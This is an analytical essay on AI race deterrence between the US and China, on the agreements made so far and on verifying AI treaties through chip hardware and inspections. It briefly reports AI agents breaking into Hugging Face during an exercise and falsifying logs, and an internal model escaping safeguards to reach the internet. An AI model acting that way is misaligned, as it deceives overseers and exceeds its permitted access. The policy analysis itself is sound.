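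Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threshold for retaliation can deter even if it is vague. American generals have suggested that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a devastating cyberattack on its infrastructure, without saying how devastating, and no rival has taken down the power grid. Rivals may have had other reasons not to attack it. A national blackout would also be obvious to everyone, whereas AI research inside a data center can cross a threshold without anyone outside knowing.

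Precise lines have drawbacks too. In the same collection as Brundage, Karl Mueller points out that an opponent can safely go right up to a precise line. Leaders also dislike commitments that leave them no choice, and American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats in the past decade.

### Can the threat stop a project?

For now, a capable state could probably disrupt a rival's leading AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest data centers are too big and hot to put underground easily, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

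The ability to sabotage an AI project may not deter a rival from starting it. Rehman and colleagues object that a state that gives up its AI program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys, so it might as well try. Suppose success is worth 100 and a state that tries and fails is 10 worse off than one that never tried. If sabotage works with probability q, trying is worth 100(1 − q) − 10q, so the state gains by trying unless q is above about 91 percent. If failure instead brought a punishment worth −1,000, as nuclear retaliation might, a chance of just over 9 percent would be enough to deter the state. Nuclear deterrence can therefore work even when retaliation is quite doubtful, but the threat of sabotage deters only if the sabotage is almost certain to succeed.

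Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of retaliation can be useful even if the rival keeps developing AI. The rival would have to either spend money on protection, which would slow its research, or choose methods less likely to provoke an attack. If it refused all demands for openness and fortified its data centers, others would at least know what it intended.

But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if the fortifications made AI projects very hard to sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile attacks and become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. This is difficult because AI companies also need better security to stop criminals and spies from stealing their models, and it would be hard to keep thieves out while leaving a way in for a rival government's saboteurs.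 Brundage wants the United States and China to agree on minimum security standards for the most advanced AI, partly to prevent such theft.

### The risk of escalation

In a September 2026 column, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Andreas Kluth compares the AI race to the game of chicken. He borrows Schelling's image of two enemies in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches.

A state that believes the AI race has a decisive prize will accept a greater risk of war. In the earlier nuclear crisis example, a government had reason to stand firm as long as that risk was below about 9.5 percent. If backing down meant permanent domination, with a payoff of −50 instead of −5, the limit would rise to about 52 percent. Belief in the prize makes a threat of sabotage more credible because the state making it has so much to lose, but the threatened state has just as much reason not to give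 in.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that MAIM could deter as reliably as nuclear weapons, in part because a victim of sabotage may not know who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this doesn't matter, since the risk of losing a project is a deterrent whoever the saboteur is. But they also say that a country can use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack is a poor warning, because the victim might take it for an accident or blame the wrong country.

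Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider sabotage self-defense against a bid for dominance, which they see as the coercive act. A government that has lost a data center to sabotage is unlikely to accept that the attack was defensive.

Hendrycks and Khoja think American action against Iran's nuclear program is a closer parallel to MAIM than the Cold War standoff is. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and neither did Iraq in 1981 or Syria in 2007, when Israel bombed their reactors. For MAIM to work, the United States and China must be willing to threaten each other's AI projects even though both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. According to Mueller, the two countries' nuclear arsenals probably do much to discourage large attacks on AI infrastructure, but smaller or deniable attacks might carry little or no risk of a nuclear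 response. MAIM's threats are therefore most credible when they are limited to small-scale sabotage, which may only delay a project.

### Is building AGI the same as using it?

The Lowy Institute's *The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026) argues that deterrence cannot work for AGI because the loser would have no second strike. It describes a "monopolist interval", the time during which one side can act without fear of retaliation. Submarines and hardened missile silos cut this interval almost to zero for nuclear weapons. AGI might extend it indefinitely, because the winner could lock the loser out of the loser's own networks before the loser knew the race was over. Hunter Ash makes the same objection, arguing that building AGI and using it as a weapon are a single act.

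This is a strong argument against waiting until a rival has AGI and then retaliating. It does not rule out MAIM, which Hendrycks and Khoja describe as preemption, but MAIM might have to work every time. The victim of a nuclear attack can still retaliate, whereas a state that failed to stop one AI project might never get another chance.

One reply is that the shared danger of losing control of AI can deter a state even if no rival can punish it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* compares this to a fear during the Manhattan Project that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. A single test would have been enough, so keeping the bomb in reserve would not have removed the danger. Scientists calculated that the risk was small and went ahead. If the risk had been large enough, even enemies would have had reason to agree not to test.

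According to the Lowy essay, fear of defeat is likely to outweigh this shared danger. In the one-shot models, whether it does depends largely on how confident each state is that its rival will hold back.

Another reply is that building AGI would not be enough to dominate a rival that has nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right that nuclear forces would survive, the winner would still have to fear retaliation. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani said that lasting nuclear deterrence would greatly limit what a state leading in AI could impose on its nuclear-armed rivals. If AI undermined that deterrence, one state could gain an unmatched ability to coerce the others.

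A government that trusts its nuclear forces has less reason to sabotage a rival's AI. It has the most reason when it thinks those forces are about to become useless, which is also when an attack is most likely to lead to a wider war. But nuclear weapons offer no protection against an AI that nobody controls. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists takeover by a misaligned superintelligence as a reason for states to feel threatened, alongside a rival's decisive advantage. A state could therefore be confident of deterring a rival government and still want to stop its AI project.

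### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller instead considers three strategies a country could use to discourage preventive attacks on its own AI projects.

- **Denial** makes an attack unlikely to succeed. A country can hide or strengthen its facilities, or spread the work across many sites. It has to pay for most of this in advance, and the attacker can look for whatever it has left unprotected. Denial also fails if attacking is very cheap. If an attack costs 1 and success is worth 100, it is worth trying with any chance of success above 1 percent.
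- **Punishment** makes an attack too costly. Retaliating only against the attacker's AI industry may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might happily accept damage to both sides, like a chess player trading a rook for a queen. Threats of heavier retaliation may be hard to believe after a small attack, and a state that expects its role to stay secret may not fear them at all.
- **Reassurance** makes it more attractive not to attack. A leading country could share technology or let others see what it is doing. It could even leave its own AI facilities vulnerable, as MAIM requires. But a country can break its promises, and Mueller warns that rivals are slow to change their minds. A country that races hard will find it more difficult to reassure others, yet showing restraint may not reassure them much either.

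These strategies can conflict because a country cannot protect its data centers as well as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival. Mueller is most positive about measures that avoid this problem. Better tracing of cyberattacks helps a country retaliate against the right target, and backup facilities help it recover. Neither does much to threaten other countries.

### Would a faster race be safer?

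Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when states do not know how far their rivals have got. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the superpowers contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten this period. To make the race steadier as well, governments would need a rough idea of their rivals' progress, for example from published test results and their use of computing power. Kreps also hopes that AGI could help prevent wars by predicting how each side would interpret the other's actions.

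Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. The superpowers had years to work out the idea of mutual destruction and set up ways to talk to each other, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. He also describes a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other so quickly that a conflict escalates before people can stop it. Competition has already shortened safety testing. Companies sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks.

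Whether a faster race is safer depends on how much it raises the danger in each year. If the chance of a preventive attack is 2 percent a year for 20 years, the chance of at least one attack is about 33 percent. Shortening the period to five years lowers that chance only if the yearly risk stays below about 7.8 percent, nearly four times the original rate.

Kreps and Brundage also disagree about how long the dangerous period will be. Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, a faster race could shorten the dangerous period only slightly. Both want more openness, but Kreps accepts that it creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that reveals its progress may fall behind one that hides it. Speeding up without solving that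 problem would leave rivals just as uncertain about what the other was doing, with less time to find out.

### Making it safer to come second

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a way to reduce the harm from an AI race, whatever its outcome. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop counters to AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The idea draws on the nuclear rivalry, in which forces that could ride out an attack made it less urgent to strike first. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a critique of MAIM, also recommends resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance, instead of threats of preventive war.

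If a country could withstand a rival's AGI, it would have less to fear from coming second and less reason to attack. It would also need less confidence in its rival's restraint before holding back itself. In the earlier stag hunt, making defeat less damaging lowered the confidence required from 71 to 44 percent.

Resilience to a rival's weapons would not prevent a loss of control, though, and Rideout does not address the speed of development. Resilience also conflicts with MAIM, because backup data centers that would help a country's AI industry survive an unprovoked attack would also help it finish a dangerous project that a rival was trying to stop.

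## What have AI rivals agreed so far, and what would a binding agreement need?

A country can protect its own data centers or threaten a rival's alone, but an agreement needs the rival's consent. The earlier models suggest that rivals should cooperate fairly easily against dangers that hurt both of them, as long as this doesn't change who is ahead. Limiting the race itself should be much harder, because each would have to give up a chance to win. By early December 2026, the United States and China had made several promises to cooperate against shared dangers, but none to limit the race.

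### What governments have promised

In November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They recognized that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." They agreed to work together to identify the risks, but each government remained free to decide what to do about them.

A year later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot check this promise, but neither leader had an obvious reason to hand the decision to a machine. The game was therefore close to harmony, in which each side does best by cooperating, whatever the other does.

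Donald Trump and Xi went a little further in September 2026. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing regular talks on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. The two countries also agreed to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

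One kind of incident the United States and China could agree to report to each other is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. If something similar happened to a Chinese power company, Washington would want Beijing to know quickly that it was an accident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

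A warning also reveals something about what the sender's AI can do, so a government may hesitate to give one. If it does, the other side may not answer. In February 2023, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

The next round of talks was due by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and two announcements followed. Bessent said they had agreed that people should be involved in any military decision that uses AI. He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits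 Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A drone's choice of target might fall under the first version but not the second.

Trump then said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. The Chinese account, relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was also general. In it, Xi told Trump that they should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

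| Agreement | What the parties promised | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Declaration, 2023** | To identify the risks of advanced AI together | What each country would do about them |
| **Biden and Xi, 2024** | To keep people in control of nuclear launch decisions | How anyone would check |
| **Trump and Xi, September 2026** | To hold regular talks and open an incident channel | Which incidents to report |
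| **Trump and Xi, November 2026** | To keep people involved in military decisions and set up guardrails | What the guardrails would be |

None of these promises slows either country down, and American officials have been open about that. Bessent said the November agreement had nothing to do with competition. Three days before the summit, the US government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. In September, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage.

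The theory predicts this when one side thinks it is winning. But this is not strong evidence for the theory, because governments often prefer vague promises even when there is no prize, as the Paris Agreement shows. The Trump administration also objects to international rules on AI in principle. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, welcomed dialogue with China but rejected "a globalist scheme of control", Stan reports.

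### What companies have done

The leading American AI companies compete with one another as well as with China, and in 2026 they began to ask for limits on themselves. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace over a span of nine hours on September 12. According to Fudenberg and Koh, over 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking Washington to back international work on tools for pacing AI.

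Amodei uses "pacing" to mean continuing to build AI but taking enough time to make each model safe, with outsiders confirming that a company has done so. Anthropic promised to give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, whatever its competitors did. Banks sometimes have resident supervisors of this kind. The evaluators would make it easier to check later promises to slow down.

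On September 29, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection that developers of the most advanced models should have: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also set no common method of testing and named no common auditor. Companies can therefore comply at whatever speed they choose.

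Two companies have delayed training. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

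Anthropic is using the delay to move engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and to train sensitive models on isolated computers that are harder to steal from. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller experiments are continuing and that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it to make future models more capable.

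Amodei called Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the time Anthropic gives up. A country that cuts its emissions alone faces the same problem, because its sacrifice does little to slow global warming.

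This comparison leaves out any improvement in the safety of Anthropic's own model, which could matter more than a few days. It also leaves out the effect on other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that responsible practices spread because competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. OpenAI responded on the day of the announcement with a proposal rather than a matching delay. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared safety standards and adjustable limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

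An agreement among the companies could reduce the disadvantage each would face by slowing down, but it might be illegal. American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to limit what they produce, and a joint delay could look like one. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

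Legislation could avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with each other. It would also bind companies that never wanted to slow down. Amodei now wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and to limit how quickly AI can improve itself. "The only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law," he wrote.

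### Can the United States slow down without China?

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American legislation is less likely to let China take the lead than many people think. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They learn from the answers of American models, from published ideas, and from methods that others have already shown to work. They would lose some of this help if American developers slowed down.

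If learning from American models saves Chinese companies six months, and American companies delay releasing each new model by another six months, the gap between them might hardly change, because the Chinese companies would be learning from models six months older. Limiting American companies' computing power would reduce their lead more, though probably not eliminate it.

If this is right, the United States could slow down somewhat without a treaty. But the advantage would shrink as Chinese companies caught up and depended less on following American ones. Delaying releases also doesn't slow the development of more capable AI inside the companies. It can even make restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress gives a firm more time to build a lead before its rival responds.

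Amodei's position shows how believing there is a prize for winning the AI race limits what companies will offer. He considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips. Chinese leaders could reasonably see this as an offer that would reduce the danger but keep China permanently in second place.

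### Why AI is harder to check than missiles

The arms agreements of 1972 limited things that satellites could count. Missile silos have no civilian use, and inspectors can count them without learning how the missiles work. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI lacks both advantages. Its civilian and military uses are often identical and deeply mixed together. The same data center could train both a medical assistant and a system for planning attacks.

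To tell these uses apart, inspectors would have to look closely at what the computers were doing, and they might learn military and commercial secrets. Any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal more than governments want to share. Vaynman and Volpe call this problem the "dead zone" of arms control.

One proposal is to make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI, instead of trying to control AI in general. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set and enforce the standards. Military systems might run on different hardware, carry watermarks that others could verify or follow particular safety procedures. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments could pay more for approved systems, help with the cost of compliance and keep non-members out of valuable markets.

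The idea resembles Robert Jervis's point that the security dilemma is milder when states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. It might reassure a country that its neighbor's hospital software was not a weapon. It would do less about a race to AGI, because a civilian company could build an AGI that any government could later use for war. Labeling an AGI civilian would not prevent people from losing control of it either. The cartel also works only if members cannot hide military work in civilian data centers, so the original problem remains on a smaller scale.

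### What could inspectors actually check?

An agreement to pace AI could avoid some of these difficulties by limiting how developers train large models, whatever the models are for. Inspectors would need to know where powerful chips were and whether anyone was using them for a forbidden training run.

| Method | What it can reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| **Satellite images, electricity use and chip registries** | Where the large data centers are and roughly how many chips they hold | Satellites can find large sites now, but registries would need cooperation from chipmakers |
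| **Resident inspectors** | How a developer trains, tests and uses its models | Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but letting in a rival government's inspectors is a much bigger step |
| **Monitoring hardware in or around chips** | What the chips have computed, and perhaps whether they will refuse forbidden work | Some parts exist, but a system that rival states could trust would need new designs and testing |

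In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND identified six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and programs for whistleblowers. They cautioned that developers had yet to build or stress-test many of the necessary technologies. Using several methods at once would help because a cheater would have to defeat all of them.

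*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* by Aarne and Petrie (2025) makes the most ambitious hardware proposal, which is to seal each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor. That processor could report facts about the chip's work without revealing everything, or stop the chip from breaking agreed rules. For example, a country could show, without revealing its data, that it had not done a training run above a certain size.

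Neither side would trust a processor that the other had designed alone. American intelligence has long been suspected of deliberately weakening an encryption standard, and a flaw in a physical enclosure might be even harder to find. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides could design the system together and justify every choice. Alternatively, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each side might also build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a strong reason to make them hard to open.

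Factories would also need monitoring. Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors take apart and examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in every thousand. If a country secretly added 1,000 altered devices to production, the chance that the sample would include at least one is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 percent. For 5,000 altered devices the chance is over 99 percent, but for 100 it is only about 10 percent. Sampling is therefore much better at preventing a large secret training run, which needs many chips, than at preventing the theft of a finished model, which might need only one altered device.

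Countries also own many chips that lack this hardware. An agreement would have to register large stocks of them and prevent anyone from gathering them in a secret data center. The limits would also need regular revision as algorithms improved. Aarne and Petrie think a basic system could expand fairly quickly, but that reaching very high confidence would take longer.

Someone would also have to decide when to change the rules built into the chips. If every major state had to approve each update, and old rules expired without one, a single state could halt the others' AI development. If two out of three states could approve an update, they could act together against the third. One answer is to let chips fall back on a basic set of permissions that allows ordinary uses but not frontier research, though this would be hard to build into early versions of the chips.

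### When does cheating pay?

Verification does not have to be perfect. It has to catch a cheat soon enough that cheating isn't worthwhile, and Aarne and Petrie give a simple condition for this. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each country. If one secretly breaks it, the other eventually finds out and both race. Winning is worth W, losing is worth 0, and the race ends in disaster for both with probability p, which is also worth 0. If the country that cheated first wins the race with probability q, it can expect

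W × (1 − p) × q.

It should keep the agreement if this is less than 1.

Suppose the agreement is worth 1 to a side, winning the race is worth 2, and racing carries a 10 percent risk of disaster. If one side cheats and the other discovers it almost immediately, the race is even and the cheater expects 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, so it does better to comply. If discovery comes late enough to give the cheater an 80 percent chance of winning, it expects 1.44 and does better to cheat. Cheating becomes the better choice when the chance of winning exceeds about 56 percent, so monitors would have to catch it before it brought much of a lead.

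Aarne and Petrie are more optimistic because their main example assumes that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement. They reason that states care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more. On that assumption, a government would cheat only if its chance of success were above 74 percent, which leaves more time to detect cheating. But they accept that the result is very sensitive to the value of winning. If a government thought winning was worth ten times as much as the agreement, it would cheat for even a 12 percent chance of success, and only a risk of disaster above 80 percent would deter it from starting an even race.

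Cheating does not benefit even a country that is certain to win the race if the danger, p, is above 1 − 1/W. This threshold is 50 percent for a prize (W) of 2 and 33 percent for a prize of 1.5. The paper mistakenly gives it as 1/W, which is the same for a prize of 2 but twice as high for a prize of 1.5.

The value of losing matters more. Setting it to 0 assumes a government would find domination by a rival exactly as bad as a global catastrophe. Some governments may feel this way, but Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. The table shows the payoff a cheat can expect if losing is better or worse than Aarne and Petrie assume, with the prize still at 2 and the risk of disaster still at 10 percent.

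| Value of losing | Cheat has a 50% chance of winning | Cheat has an 80% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| **−1** | 0.45 | 1.26 |
| **0** | 0.9 | 1.44 |
| **0.5** | 1.13 | 1.53 |

If a country's payoff from losing the race is above about 0.22, it has reason to cheat on a rival that is keeping its word, even when detection is immediate, because it has less to fear from the race that follows.

The condition also assumes that the other country is sure to comply. Suppose again that losing is worth 0, and that a country that cheats alone has a 55 percent chance of winning. Cheating alone is then worth 0.99, slightly less than if both comply. But a country that complies while its rival cheats gets only 0.81, and if both cheat, each gets 0.9. A country should therefore comply only if it is more than 90 percent confident that its rival will. If faster detection lowers the cheater's chance of winning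 to 52 percent, the required confidence falls to 36 percent. Good monitoring therefore makes an agreement possible between countries that trust each other very little.

These odds depend on the type of agreement. If the hardware only reports violations, the other side can respond quickly, which keeps the race fairly even. But both countries still have many unrestricted chips, so the race could be very fast and dangerous if the agreement collapsed. If the hardware blocks violations, cheating is harder. But a country that gets around the block can move ahead while its rival's chips are still restricted, so its chance of winning may be higher.

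A country that is already ahead may not want to join. Aarne and Petrie write that joining could still make sense for a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning. But with their preferred prize of 1.5 and a 10 percent risk, racing would bring that leader 1.08, compared with 1 from the agreement. It would join only if the risk were above about 17 percent or the other side offered it more. Trump has reasoned similarly that a country in the lead doesn't open up its technology.

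### Can an agreement shrink the prize?

Rivals could also try to make cooperation more valuable relative to winning, for example by sharing the benefits of AI among the countries that keep the agreement, perhaps through access to the best models or to computing power. In the example with late detection, a country that cheats expects a payoff of 1.44, so sharing would have to raise the value of the agreement from 1 to more than 1.44.

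The sharing would have to stop if a country cheated. If the winner of a race was sure to share its gains anyway, losing would be less painful and, as the table shows, cheating would be more attractive. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, a better second place makes countries less likely to race, but in that model one country comes second even if both hold back. Under the agreement described here, a country would come second only if the agreement broke down.

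A promise to share benefits in the distant future would also face James Fearon's problem, since a country that had gained lasting control could ignore it. A promise to share them every year, starting before anyone has AGI, would be more credible because each side could stop cooperating if the other stopped sharing.

The Chinese and US governments show little sign that they would agree on this. In 2025, Xi said that an AI cooperation organization, which China has since launched, could make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The United States opposes governing AI through international bodies and, as the leader in AI, has less to gain from sharing.

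A joint project would go further, with the rivals building the most advanced AI together. Neither could then win alone, and if the project broke up, both would leave with much the same technology. The chance of winning after a breakup, which is part of the compliance condition, would therefore stay near 50 percent. But the leader would have to give up its lead at the start. Each partner might also use what it learned in a secret project at home, so they would still need verification. The Baruch Plan of 1946 failed over similar questions of who would give up what first. Even in space exploration, which offers a much smaller military advantage than AGI might, American law has barred NASA since 2011 from working directly with the Chinese government without special approval.

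Trade penalties could discourage cheating, much as tariffs on outsiders would discourage countries from staying out of William Nordhaus's climate club. If a cheating country was certain to pay, a penalty worth 0.44 would cancel its gain from late detection. But a country that gained a decisive advantage could refuse to pay or force others to lift the penalty. If the cheating country paid only after losing the race, which would happen 18 percent of the time in the example, the penalty would have to be worth more than 2.4, over twice the value of the whole agreement. Trade penalties are therefore better suited to small violations, or to keeping countries in an agreement when no single breakthrough would be decisive.

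Advanced chips are the most obvious thing to withhold, because AI developers need them and few companies can make them. The United States already restricts their sale to China, so it has less left to threaten. It could instead offer to relax the restrictions in return for inspections, as long as the chips it sold carried monitoring hardware. That offer may lose value over time. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy with a license while it built up its own industry, although he thought that industry was many years behind.
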